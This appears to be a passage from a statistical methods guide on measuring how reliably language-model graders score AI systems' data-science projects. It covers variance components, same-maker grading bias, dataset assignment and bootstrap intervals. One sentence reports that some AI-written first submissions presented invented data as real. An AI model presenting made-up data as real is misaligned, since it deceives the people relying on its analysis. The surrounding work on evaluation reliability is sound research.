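If 1.17 is a ratio of variances, the family accounts for 1.17 / 2.17, or about 54 per cent, of the interaction. Averaging three graders from one maker would then leave .54 + .46/3 = .69 of a single grader's interaction variance, while averaging three from different makers would leave .33. Anand nevertheless found that mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders required. One likely reason is that the analysis counts errors shared by a whole panel as signal.

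### The full model

Each project belongs to one AI system, so projects are nested in systems. Every grader scores every project on every rubric item, and does so more than once. Write s for the system, p for the project, g for the grader, i for the rubric item and r for the run, with a colon meaning "within". The score is then

X(s,p,g,i,r) = μ + ν(s) + ν(p:s) + ν(g) + ν(i) + ν(sg) + ν(si) + ν(gi) + ν(sgi) + ν(pg:s) + ν(pi:s) + ν(pgi:s) + ν(r)

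Each term except μ has a variance component. The last column below assumes that the team compares systems on their rubric totals and keeps the same rubric, so the items are fixed.

| Component | What it describes | Role in comparing AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(s) | Some systems do better work | Signal |
| σ²(p:s) | One system's projects vary in quality | Error, reduced by more projects |
| σ²(g) | Some graders are more severe | None, if every grader scores everything |
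| σ²(i) | Some rubric items earn lower scores | None |
| σ²(sg) | Graders disagree about whole systems | Error, reduced only by more graders |
| σ²(si) | Systems have different strengths | Not error with a fixed rubric |
| σ²(gi) | Graders are severe on different items | None, if every grader scores everything |
| σ²(sgi) | Graders disagree about a system's strengths | Error, reduced only by more graders |
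| σ²(pg:s) | Graders disagree about single projects | Error, reduced by more projects or graders |
| σ²(pi:s) | One system's projects have different weak points | Error, reduced by more projects |
| σ²(pgi:s) | Graders disagree about single items in single projects | Error, reduced by more projects or graders |
| σ²(r) | A grader's score changes on a second reading | Error, reduced by more projects, graders or runs |

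For rubric totals, the terms with i fold into the others, and the relative error variance is

σ²(δ) = σ²(p:s)/n(p) + σ²(sg)/n(g) + σ²(pg:s)/(n(p) × n(g)) + σ²(r)/(n(p) × n(g) × n(r))

where n(p) is the number of projects per system.

The run term depends on whether the grader receives the rubric whole or one item at a time. In Alexander's arrangement, one call covers the whole rubric, so the scores from that call may be too high on every item, and the item-level model needs an additional term for the call. Hughes and Alexander's pipeline makes a separate call for each item, so the model does not need this term.

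As in the simpler model, the G study needs a second run even if later scoring will use only one. The second run makes it possible to separate lasting disagreement, here ν(pgi:s), from noise, ν(r).

### Who chooses the dataset

The term ν(p:s) covers everything that makes one of a system's projects better than another. If the team assigns the datasets, it can divide this term into three:

ν(p:s) = ν(d) + ν(sd) + ν(a:sd)

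The first part, ν(d), is how easily dataset d lends itself to a good project. The second is whether system s does unusually well or badly with that dataset. The third is the variation between attempts, a, by the same system on the same dataset. When every system works on the same datasets, the first part is equal for all of them and cancels out of the comparison. Separating the other two requires at least two attempts by each system on each dataset. Song and colleagues' students all answered the same questions, which isolates each question's difficulty, but each student answered each question only once, so a student's particular trouble with a question can't be separated from variation between attempts.

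None of this is possible when systems choose their own datasets, because their choices hardly overlap. In Alexander's study, GPT-6 Sol used the US Geological Survey's earthquake catalogue in 10 of its 21 final submissions, and the other six systems used it only twice between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash used one of two Toronto datasets in 15 of its 21, and Opus 5.5 was the only other system to use either. If the earthquake data happen to suit the rubric, having GPT-6 Sol write more projects wouldn't remove its advantage, since it would probably keep choosing the same data.

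It seems better to assign datasets in the main experiment and to study the choice of data in a smaller one, where every system chooses from the same list and the team records what it picks. If systems choose their own data in the main experiment, the benchmark measures both how well they choose data and how well they analyse it, and a low score doesn't show which ability is lacking. There is still a decent argument for letting them choose, because finding a question and suitable data is part of data science, and the original student assignment tests it. A system that reliably picks tractable data arguably deserves the credit.

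### Looking for same-maker preference

To find out whether graders favour their own makers' systems, the team needs systems and graders from the same set of makers, with every grader scoring every system. These invented averages, out of 45, show the idea:

| | Grader from maker A | Grader from maker B |
|---|---|---|
| System from maker A | 38 | 31 |
| System from maker B | 36 | 33 |

Each grader ranks its own maker's system first. Maker A's grader gives 5 points more on average than the other grader, which is an ordinary difference in severity, but it gives 7 points more to its own maker's system and only 3 more to the other. This 4-point difference doesn't depend on how severe either grader is or how good either system is, because both cancel in the subtraction.

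The table doesn't show which grader is biased. If maker B's grader is accurate, B's system is better by 2 points and A's grader has a 4-point bias. If maker A's grader is accurate, the reverse holds. Graders from a third maker or human marks would help decide between these explanations.

Alexander's study has the right layout, with seven models that each write projects and grade everyone's. On average, a model marked its own final submissions about 9 percentage points higher than the other six did. Differences in graders' severity largely cancel out of this average, because each model counts equally as a grader of its own work and as an outside grader. They don't cancel for individual models. Opus 5.5 marked its own work 7 points lower than the others did, but it was also the strictest grader, averaging 55 per cent across all its marks, while the two most lenient graders averaged 78. It may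 therefore still have marked its own projects less strictly than everyone else's.

The 9-point average also comes almost entirely from two models, Haiku 4.5 (37 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (23 points). The other five range from −7 to 8 and nearly cancel out. Haiku 4.5 gave its own first submissions 54 per cent, whereas Opus 5.5 gave them 2 per cent. Most of those submissions scored zero because they presented invented data as real, so Haiku 4.5 may have missed a fault that it would also miss in other systems' work.

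A fuller analysis would look for a pattern across the whole interaction:

ν(sg) = a × self(s,g) + b × maker(s,g) + remainder

Here self equals 1 when the system and the grader are the same model, and maker equals 1 when they are different models from the same company (siblings). Each equals 0 otherwise. The coefficient a measures a model's preference for its own work, and b measures its preference for a sibling's work. Estimating b requires at least two models from some makers. Alexander included two models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives four sibling pairs among the 49 combinations of system and grader, but reports no separate result for them.

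Self-preference explained only .8 to 4.8 per cent of the system-by-grader variance in Anand's data, so most of the disagreement between graders has other causes and would remain if a team stopped models from marking their own work. Even so, a small share of the variance can reflect a large bias towards a few systems. If one in 14 of the systems each grader scored used the grader's own model, a share of 4.8 per cent would mean a bias of about .85 standard deviations of the interaction, which could easily reorder two systems near the top of a leaderboard.

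### Collecting and recording the scores

Even a well-designed experiment can fail when it is run, and the failure can look like a good result. Anand sent requests to the models through a gateway, which stored each response and returned the copy whenever the same request arrived again. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeat readings were byte-identical copies, so the run variance came out as zero and the graders appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed because each record included the response's identifier, and the copies had the same one. Repeated scores alone would be weaker evidence of copying, since graders sometimes give the same score again, as Hughes and Alexander's did.

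The second failure effectively removed a grader from the data, although it was still in the planned design. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anand had limited the reply to little more than the length of a score, so these models returned empty replies without any error message. In a later experiment with longer prompts, a cheap OpenAI model returned so many empty replies that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 questions.

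Missing scores do little harm if they are missing at random. In the tutorial's simulated data, deleting 3 per cent of the ratings changed no variance component by more than .001. In real experiments, though, scores tend to be missing for a reason. In Alexander's study, 51 gradings produced no score because the submission was too long for the grader to read, so the missing scores were those of the longest projects. Haiku 4.5 also returned 49 unusable grades in roughly 600 gradings, but repeating the request eventually produced a usable grade each time.

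For every call, the team should save the full reply, the score for each rubric item, the date and time, the exact model version and provider, a fingerprint of the prompt, the response identifier and the number of retries. It should also run each project's code once and give all the graders the same record of that run, as Alexander did when comparing repeated readings. Otherwise a download that fails in one run but not another would look like disagreement between graders.

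Few published papers disclose enough for a reader to check any of this. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 of them and had a language model code what each one reported. Of these, 227 used a language-model grader to compare systems:

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the grading model | 91.2% |
| Number of questions or tasks | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
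| Exact version of the grading model | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the responses | 15.9% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the text gives 227. A person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers. The hand and automated coding agreed closely on repetition (16.7 and 20.0 per cent) but not on model versions (73 and 53 per cent), so the figure for versions is unreliable. The figure for repetition is probably too high, because it includes papers that repeated the evaluation only to swap the order of the responses. According to Anand, no published work specifies which graders would have been acceptable substitutes for those it used.

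### A small design

A team could start with six models, two from each of three makers, and use all six both to produce projects and to grade them. Each model makes two independent attempts at each of four assigned datasets, which gives 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 projects. Each model then scores every project twice, applying the whole rubric in one call each time, which takes 48 × 6 × 2 = 576 calls.

A small addition would test how much the scores depend on the prompt's wording. The team takes 12 of the projects, two from each system, and has every grader score them once with each of two other wordings of the prompt. This adds 12 projects × 6 graders × 2 wordings = 144 calls, for a total of 720. With a separate call for each item of a 17-item rubric, the total would be 12,240.

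In the main part of Alexander's study, the average cost was about 10 cents per grading and 68 cents per first submission, across seven models with very different prices. At those rates, the 720 grading calls would cost about $71 and the 48 projects about $33.

The design gives 36 pairs of system and grader. In six, a model scores its own work, in six it scores its sibling's, and the remaining 24 provide the comparison. With only six graders, the 95 per cent interval for the severity variance would run from about .4 to 6 times the estimate, ignoring small corrections for other components. The system-by-grader interaction is estimated from more data, so its interval would be narrower, from about .6 to 1.9 times the estimate. If money is short, the team could repeat the readings for only half of the projects, which would save 144 calls and keep all six graders.

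## Estimating the variance components

A person can estimate the variance components from a small table of scores by hand in a few minutes, and software does essentially the same arithmetic for larger tables.

### Five projects and three graders

Suppose three graders each mark the same five projects once, out of 45. These scores are invented:

| Project | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average |
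|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 33 | 36 | 35.67 |
| 2 | 34 | 30 | 32 | 32.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 28.00 |
| 4 | 25 | 21 | 20 | 22.00 |
| 5 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 17.33 |
| Average | 29.00 | 25.00 | 27.00 | 27.00 |

The first step is to calculate three mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that are free to vary.

For projects, the squared distances of the five averages from 27 add up to 219.56. Each average covers three scores, so we multiply by 3, then divide by 4 degrees of freedom to get 164.67. For graders, the squared distances are 4, 4 and 0. Each grader's average covers five scores, so we multiply the sum of these distances by 5, then divide by 2 degrees of freedom to get 20.00.

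The residual is the difference between a mark and the value predicted from the project and grader averages. Grader B gave project 3 a mark of 24. The project averages 28 and grader B's marks average 2 points below the overall mean, so the prediction is 26 and the residual is −2. The fifteen squared residuals add up to 19.33, and dividing by (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 gives an estimated residual variance of 2.42.

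The mean squares for projects and graders both contain some residual noise as well as the variance we want. Their expected values are

E[MS(p)] = σ²(pg) + 3σ²(p)

E[MS(g)] = σ²(pg) + 5σ²(g)

E[MS(pg)] = σ²(pg)

Putting the observed mean squares on the left and solving gives the components:

σ²(p) = (164.67 − 2.42) / 3 = 54.08

σ²(g) = (20.00 − 2.42) / 5 = 3.52

σ²(pg) = 2.42

The variance of the five project averages is 54.89, which overestimates the project variance by .81, a third of the residual, because each average still contains some noise. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias in estimates of how much AI systems differ in ability, and corrects it with the same kind of subtraction.

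For a single grader, the two coefficients are

54.08 / (54.08 + 2.42) = .957 (generalisability)

54.08 / (54.08 + 3.52 + 2.42) = .901 (dependability)

The .957 means that when one grader marks all the projects, about 96 per cent of the variance in its marks reflects differences between the projects. It is also roughly the correlation we would expect between two graders' marks, because 54.08 is exactly the average covariance between pairs of graders and 54.08 + 2.42 is the average variance of one grader's marks.

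The dependability of .901 applies when the mark itself matters and any of the graders might have given it. About 90 per cent of the variance in such marks comes from the projects, and the rest from grader severity and the residual. The typical error in one mark is √(3.52 + 2.42), or about 2.4 points. Removing the two weakest projects narrows the range of quality and lowers the dependability to .66.

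### What the residual contains

Each grader read each project only once, so the residual variance of 2.42 combines lasting disagreement between graders with noise that would change on a second reading. The balance between the two affects whether a team should pay for repeat readings. Having one grader read each project three times would cut the relative error variance from 2.42 to .81 if the residual is all noise, but would leave it at 2.42 if the residual is all lasting disagreement.

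With two runs per cell, the differences between a grader's two marks for the same project give a separate mean square for runs:

E[MS(pg)] = σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg)

E[MS(r)] = σ²(r)

If the run variance were 1.0, about what Hughes and Alexander's grader showed, the variance from lasting disagreement would be 2.42 − 1.0 = 1.42. Averaging three readings would then reduce the relative error variance to 1.42 + 1.0/3 = 1.75.

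This kind of residual can be large. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) had 24 automated scoring systems each mark two essays from each of 300 English exam candidates, scoring each essay once. The residual was the largest component, at 34.1 per cent of the variance, and Gui counts all of it as error. But the systems were frozen after training, so a second run would presumably have returned the same scores, and most of the residual is probably lasting disagreement between the systems.

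### Larger designs and the software

The small design at the end of the previous section has six AI systems, eight projects from each, six graders and two runs. Leaving the assigned datasets aside for the moment, its rubric totals have these expected mean squares:

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| System | 5 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg:s) + 16σ²(sg) + 12σ²(p:s) + 96σ²(s) |
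| Project within system | 42 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg:s) + 12σ²(p:s) |
| Grader | 5 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg:s) + 16σ²(sg) + 96σ²(g) |
| System × grader | 25 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg:s) + 16σ²(sg) |
| Project × grader | 210 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(pg:s) |
| Run | 288 | σ²(r) |

Each multiplier is the number of scores that share the effect. For instance, every system has 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 scores. The components again come from subtraction, starting at the bottom of the table. The one for systems is

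σ²(s) = (MS(s) − MS(p:s) − MS(sg) + MS(pg:s)) / 96

This method requires the same number of scores in every cell (balanced data). If some scores are missing, the usual choice is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, after correcting for the overall mean also being an estimate. Ordinary maximum likelihood omits this correction, and in the five-project example it would underestimate the project component by nearly a fifth.

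When the data are balanced and no estimate is negative, REML and the mean squares give the same variance estimates. In the simulated ratings from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the two agreed to three decimal places.

The standard free software for REML is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The data need one row per score, with columns for the system, project, grader and total. The model is then

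```
total ~ 1 + (1 | system) + (1 | project) + (1 | grader) +
        (1 | system:grader) + (1 | project:grader)
```

| Term | What it adds to the model |
|---|---|
| `1` | The overall mean |
| `(1 \| system)` | A deviation for each AI system; the variance of these deviations is σ²(s) |
| `(1 \| project)` | A deviation for each project around its system's average, σ²(p:s) |
| `(1 \| grader)` | A deviation for each grader, which is its severity, σ²(g) |
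| `(1 \| system:grader)` | A deviation for each pairing of system and grader, σ²(sg) |
| `(1 \| project:grader)` | A deviation for each pairing of project and grader, σ²(pg:s) |
| Residual (automatic) | The difference between runs, σ²(r) |

Every project needs its own label, because if each system's projects are numbered 1 to 8, the program treats all six projects numbered 1 as the same project. With only one run per cell, the formula must omit the last term, which would be the same as the residual. When all systems work on the same datasets, the formula also needs `(1 | dataset)`, `(1 | system:dataset)` and `(1 | dataset:grader)`.

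Using REML to retain incomplete data can noticeably change the generalisability coefficient. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work on a task. One model had no valid scores on one benchmark. Gringras dropped that model to keep the data balanced and got a coefficient of .25. A REML fit that kept all six models gave .37. Some of that difference must come from including the sixth model rather than from the estimation method.

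### When there are only two or three graders

The grader component of 3.52 is estimated from three averages. Under the usual normal assumptions, its 95 per cent interval runs from .6 to about 157. With those two values in the formula, the dependability coefficient, estimated at .901, could be anywhere from .25 to .95. The generalisability coefficient is unaffected.

Bayesian estimation can help by adding outside knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the component, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible. For example, the prior for the standard deviation of severity could be half of a normal curve with a scale of 5 points. This allows gaps of several points between graders but makes gaps of 20 very unlikely.

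With that prior, and the residual held at 2.42, the data from the three graders give a posterior median of 2.6 points and a 95 per cent interval from .9 to 8. Without a prior, the interval in the same units is .8 to 12.5, so the prior removes the implausibly high values. But if the prior's scale is 10 instead of 5, the upper limit rises to about 13, which shows that with only three graders the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

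*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) warns that a common "weakly informative" prior, an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to .01, strongly favours variances close to zero. Messing suggests half-t priors, which resemble the half-normal prior above but have longer tails.

A team that treats the graders as fixed doesn't need the grader variance. It can report that A marked 2 points above the average, B marked 2 points below it, and C matched it. In lme4, the team would replace `(1 | grader)` with `grader` in the model formula.

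### Negative estimates

Because the variance components are estimated by subtraction, an estimate can be negative even though a true variance can't. Suppose the three graders had averaged 27.2, 27.0 and 26.8, with the same residual mean square as before. The grader mean square would be .20, and the estimated grader component would be (.20 − 2.42) / 5 = −.44.

Negative estimates are common when the true component is very small. If the three graders were equally severe, the estimate would be negative about 59 per cent of the time in a design of this size. When lme4 fits the model by REML, it instead limits the estimate to zero and warns of a "singular" fit. In simulations of drug stability data, *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (2026) found that REML estimated a true variance of zero as exactly zero in 52 to 57 per cent of datasets.

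Researchers conventionally set negative estimates to zero before calculating coefficients, as Gui did. GENOVA, an older program that NCME demonstrates in its slides, prints both the raw and the zeroed estimates, and a report should probably include both. A zero means only that the component couldn't be distinguished from zero with the available data. *Analysis of variance*, a paper on Bayesian and classical approaches to the method, warns that treating such a component as exactly zero makes other estimates look more precise than they are.

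Priors keep the variance estimate away from zero, but they can also let it grow too large. *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016) compared a maximum-likelihood method with a Bayesian approximation on simulated yes-or-no data. The maximum-likelihood method sometimes returned variances of zero, while the Bayesian approximation sometimes returned unrealistically large ones.

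### Scores near the maximum

A single set of variance components is appropriate only if the error is about the same size for every project, which is not the case near the top of the scale. A project that earns 44 out of 45 has almost no room to score higher, so graders will seem to agree about it and repeat runs will seem consistent, even if the graders couldn't tell it from a better one.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for how reliability changes with ability on questions marked right or wrong:

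ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / (I(θ) × σ²(p))

Here θ is the system's ability, σ²(p) is the variance of ability among systems, and I(θ) is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the questions, where P is the system's chance of passing each one. With 200 equally difficult questions and an ability variance of 1, a system that passes half of them has an I of 50 and a reliability of .98, while one that passes 99 per cent has an I of 1.98 and a reliability of .49. A benchmark could therefore have a high overall coefficient and still separate the best systems poorly.

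The simplest check is to split the projects into high and low scorers and estimate the error components in each group. Gui similarly split essays by how unpredictable their wording was. Dependability fell from .88 for roughly the most predictable third to .84 for the least predictable, a modest difference that did not show in the single pooled figure.

### Ordinal and yes-or-no items

The calculations so far treat scores as evenly spaced numbers. That is reasonable for a total out of 45, but less so for a single rubric item scored 0, 1 or 2, where the step from 0 to 1 may be much harder than the step from 1 to 2. Stanford AIMS Lab considers equal spacing usually defensible with five or more roughly even categories. Most items in Hughes and Alexander's rubric are worth at most 4 points.

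For shorter scales, an ordinal model assumes an underlying quality, η, and a set of thresholds, τ. The chance of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − τ(k))))

In an ordinal model, a grader that rarely gives full marks, even to strong projects, has a high top threshold. The ordinary model has no thresholds, so it counts this tendency partly as severity and partly as disagreement about particular projects. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends checking the ordinary results against an ordinal model whenever many scores fall at the bottom or top of a short scale.

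For yes-or-no items, the analyst can work with probabilities or with their logits, where the logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Differences near 0 or 100 per cent count for far more on the logit scale. For example, an increase of 5 percentage points is a change of .20 logits from 50 to 55 per cent, but 1.84 logits from 94 to 99 per cent.

The choice of scale can greatly change a component's estimated share of the variance. In Messing's safety data, three graders judged whether responses were safe, and 94 per cent of the verdicts were "safe". The interaction between responses and graders made up 44 per cent of the variance on the probability scale and 87 per cent on the logit scale.

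The logit model fixes its residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, which here was only 1.8 per cent of the total. The interaction variance must therefore have been about 160, a standard deviation of nearly 13 logits. For comparison, a shift of 4.6 logits is enough to move a probability from 50 to 99 per cent. This means that each grader gave nearly the same verdict each time it graded a given response, but the graders disagreed about a minority of the responses.

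The largest component is the same on both scales, but run-to-run noise drops from second place to fourth, although Messing says the ranking does not change. Neither set of percentages is more correct than the other, but for a rubric that adds up points, the probability scale seems more useful because its components are in the same units as the total. A report that gives percentages for yes-or-no items should name the scale.

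### Items with different maximum points

Rubric items rarely carry equal points, and this can create variance components that have nothing to do with the projects. Hughes and Alexander's 17 items have maximums between 1 and 5. Suppose every project earned 60 per cent of the points on every item. The average would be 3 on the five-point item and .6 on the one-point items, and the variance of the 17 averages would be .63. All the items are equally hard in this example, but an analyst might interpret that variance as a difference in difficulty.

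The interaction between projects and items has the same fault. If one project earns 80 per cent on every item and another earns 40 per cent, they are 2 points apart on a five-point item and .4 apart on a one-point item. In the raw scores, the better project therefore looks particularly strong on the five-point item.

Dividing each score by the item's maximum removes both problems. It also gives every item equal weight, which the rubric doesn't, and makes the yes-or-no items look noisy because they can only score 0 or 1. The rescaled scores are therefore suitable for studying the items, but the reliability of the total should be calculated from the original points, including the covariances between items.

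### Intervals for the components

The bootstrap gives intervals without assuming that the data are normal. In the five-by-three example, the analyst draws five projects at random with replacement, keeps all three marks for each one, and recalculates the components. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

The analyst should draw whole projects, not individual marks, because marks for the same project are correlated. If the AI systems worked on shared datasets, the analyst should draw whole datasets, with every system's projects on them. A project drawn twice needs two different labels, or the software will treat its second set of marks as extra runs.

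The bootstrap estimates are too small when there are few projects. Over all possible draws from the five projects, the project component averages 43.3 instead of 54.08, because a duplicated project adds no new variation. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects the average.

Drawing graders as well is harder to justify. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data. A common approximation, described in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), is to draw the rows and columns separately and keep the cells where they meet. If project 3 is drawn twice and grader B three times, the mark grader B gave project 3 enters the new table six times, following the counting rule in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018).

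This method slightly overstates the uncertainty of an average, which errs on the safe side, but this may not hold for variance components. It also fails with three graders, because only 6 of the 27 possible draws include all three, and 3 consist of one grader repeated. It seems better to draw only projects or datasets, and to state that the interval applies only to these graders.

An alternative is to simulate new data from the fitted model, refit it each time, and look at the spread of the estimates. Messing found that simpler intervals, which treat the estimated components as exact, contained the true value only 80 to 90 per cent of the time when a facet had about three levels, and that simulation restored coverage to the intended 95 per cent. The simulation method requires the model to be roughly right.

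### Error variance and system variance

A study can estimate some variance components much more precisely than others. In the design with six AI systems, the run variance has 288 degrees of freedom, so its 95 per cent interval would extend from about .86 to 1.19 times the estimate. Like grader severity, the variance between systems has only 5 degrees of freedom, so at best its interval would also extend from .4 to 6 times the estimate. More graders or runs would barely narrow that interval. With thirty systems, it would still extend from about .6 to 1.8 times the estimate.

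Gringras estimated a generalisability coefficient of .25 from more than 50,000 scored responses but only five models. When Gringras resampled whole models 10,000 times, the interval ran from 0 to .88, so the composite score could be anything from useless to very good. Gui's bootstrap intervals for dependability, based on groups of about 200 essays, were .03 to .07 wide. However, Gui resampled only the essays, so these intervals don't account for the choice of scoring systems.

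A team with only a few systems can estimate the likely error in each system's score much more confidently than it can estimate a reliability coefficient, because only the coefficient depends on the variance between systems. The team still needs enough projects and graders to estimate the error components.

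## How large the grader's share has been in studies of LLM grading

In the Californian science test, the components involving raters made up about half a per cent of the variance. In studies of language-model graders, differences in severity alone account for between zero and 21 per cent, and disagreement about particular responses accounts for between 1.5 and 44 per cent. Some of this range is due to differences between the graders, but much of it is due to the material they marked and how each study defined its components.

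### The studies and their components

Among experiments with official answers, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found the smallest share for graders. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national school exams in eight subjects, including English, physics and civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six configurations and 144 answers. Each configuration then graded every answer three times. The answer accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variance in scores, the grader for 0.2 per cent and the interaction between them for 4.3 per cent.

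Lin calculated these shares from averages over the three readings, so they contain only a third of the noise between runs. Lin reports a reliability of .922 for a single reading, using a coefficient equivalent to the dependability coefficient for one grader. Severity, interaction and noise together therefore make up 7.8 per cent of the variance in a single score. The 95.6 per cent also includes differences in difficulty between questions, so it doesn't measure how well the grading separates one model's work from another's.

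Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a grader share about 80 times as large. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essay accounted for 56.7 per cent of the variance, the grader for 16.7 per cent, the interaction between essay and grader for 14.3 per cent and repeated runs for 7.8 per cent. The remaining 4.5 per cent involved the essay topics. The most lenient grader averaged 219 points more than the most severe, and the standard deviation of severity was 64 points. If differences between topics count as signal, one reading by one grader has a generalisability of .72 and a dependability of .60.

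Sunkavalli ran the graders at a temperature of 0.7, which caused much of the variance between runs. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38 and 100 per cent of that variance, depending on the model. Severity hardly changed, and no grader's average moved by more than 9 points.

Messing reports variance components that differ greatly between tasks. The safety experiment from the previous section used 141 responses, five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The interaction between response and grader made up 43.9 per cent of the variance on the probability scale. In another experiment, three graders rated how conservative 150 responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. The response accounted for 72.4 per cent of the variance, the grader for 1.7 per cent and the interaction between them for 12.8 per cent.

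When the graders instead had to choose between two responses, the grader's share rose to 20.7 per cent and the interaction to 29.7 per cent. A small difference in judgement can reverse a forced choice but might not change a score on a five-point scale. Messing warns that the two experiments also differed in how the question was asked, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the scoring method.

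Song and colleagues publish the variance components, so the shares can be calculated. Their students wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, and both AI and human graders gave each text an overall mark from 0 to 6. For the stories, differences in severity account for 3.5 per cent of the variance in the seven AI graders' marks and 13.2 per cent in the two human graders' marks. For the emails, the figures are zero and 8.4 per cent.

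The human marks were still more reliable. With two texts of each type and two graders, the generalisability coefficient was .81 for the human graders and .71 for the AI graders. The AI graders were similar in average severity but ranked the students less consistently, especially on individual texts. For the stories, the residual component was .311 among the AI graders and .068 among the human graders, although the residual also includes any noise between runs.

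In the simulated data of the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, repeated runs of one configuration agree almost perfectly (.91 to .94), yet a single score has a generalisability coefficient of only .74 across prompts and models. The largest source of error is the models' disagreement about individual responses, which the common check of rerunning one configuration cannot detect.

The table gives percentages of total variance and leaves out components for topics, tasks and prompts, so most rows don't add up to 100. A dash marks a component with no figure in the study's text.

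| Study | Object of measurement | Graders | Object | Grader | Grader × object | Runs or residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, exam questions | Answer | 6 settings of 2 models | 95.6 | 0.2 | 4.3 | Averaged over 3 runs |
| Sunkavalli, essays | Essay | 12 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| Messing, safety | Response | 3 | – | – | 43.9 | – |
| Messing, ideology ratings | Response | 3 | 72.4 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
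| Messing, ideology choices | Pair of responses | 3 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| Song and colleagues, stories | Student | 7 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 30.4 |
| Song and colleagues, emails | Student | 7 | 24.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 28.6 |
| *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (simulated) | Response | 3 | 67.5 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

These shares are not directly comparable, mainly because the objects of measurement differ. Lin and Sunkavalli treat each answer or essay as the object. If we treat each story in the study by Song and colleagues the same way, the object's share rises from 34 to 50 per cent with the same scores, because differences between stories by the same student now count as signal. The share for graders' disagreement about the object rises from 9 to 46 per cent, because it now includes disagreement about individual stories. Anand uses a broader object, the AI system, which makes the signal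 much smaller.

The grader's share also depends on what counts as a grader. The tutorial treats models and prompts as separate facets. If each combination of model and prompt counts as a grader instead, grader severity accounts for 8.6 per cent of the variance in the tutorial's simulated data, up from 4.8 per cent, and the interaction between graders and responses accounts for 17.2 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent.

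Messing treats the three graders as fixed and divides the sum of their squared deviations by three. A random-effects estimate would divide by two, which would raise the grader's share of the variance in the ideology ratings from 1.7 to about 2.5 per cent.

### How widely the answers differ

When responses vary more in quality, a grader whose errors stay the same size accounts for a smaller share of the variance and has higher reliability, as the earlier examples showed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that such statistics can therefore describe the set of responses while appearing to describe the grader.

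If the error stays constant, a simple formula predicts how reliability changes with the spread:

ρ′ = kρ / (kρ + 1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the original reliability, ρ′ is the new one, and k is the new variance of the objects divided by the old variance. If Sunkavalli's essays had been half as spread out, k would be 1/4, and the generalisability coefficient would fall from .72 to .39. The grader's share would rise from 17 to 30 per cent with no change in any grader's severity. If the essays had been twice as spread out, the coefficient would be .91 and the grader's share 6 per cent.

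How a study samples its material can therefore change its conclusions. Sunkavalli stratified the essays by their human scores and expects that an unstratified sample would have a larger essay component and a smaller grader share. The opposite also seems possible. If the strata contributed similar numbers of weak, average and strong essays, the sample would vary more than the essays in an ordinary exam, and the grader share in such an exam would be higher than the published figure.

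Lin's results allow a direct test of the formula. Lin divided the 24 questions into four groups of six according to how much scoring guidance the exam board had published. The table gives the reliability of a single reading, the average gap between the six graders' highest and lowest scores for an answer, and the standard deviation of the answers' average scores. The last two are fractions of full marks.

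| Published guidance | Reliability | Gap between graders | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a reference answer only | .466 | .080 | .043 |
| One criterion with two levels | .983 | .019 | .276 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | .953 | .092 | .221 |
| Two or more criteria | .944 | .085 | .233 |

The questions without a rubric have by far the lowest reliability. The gap between graders is about the same on these questions as in the last two rows, but the spread of the answers is about five times narrower. If we take the third row, where reliability is .953, and shrink the spread from .221 to .043, the formula gives a reliability of .43. The actual figure for the questions without a rubric is slightly higher, at .466, so the narrow spread is enough to explain the whole drop.

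Most of these questions asked for free-form writing, and the scores may have been so close together because the six configurations wrote equally good essays. The graders may also be unable to tell good prose from very good prose. Lin points out that only human markers could settle this. The average scores stayed within about .04 of one another even on essays graded with a more detailed rubric of 26 levels.

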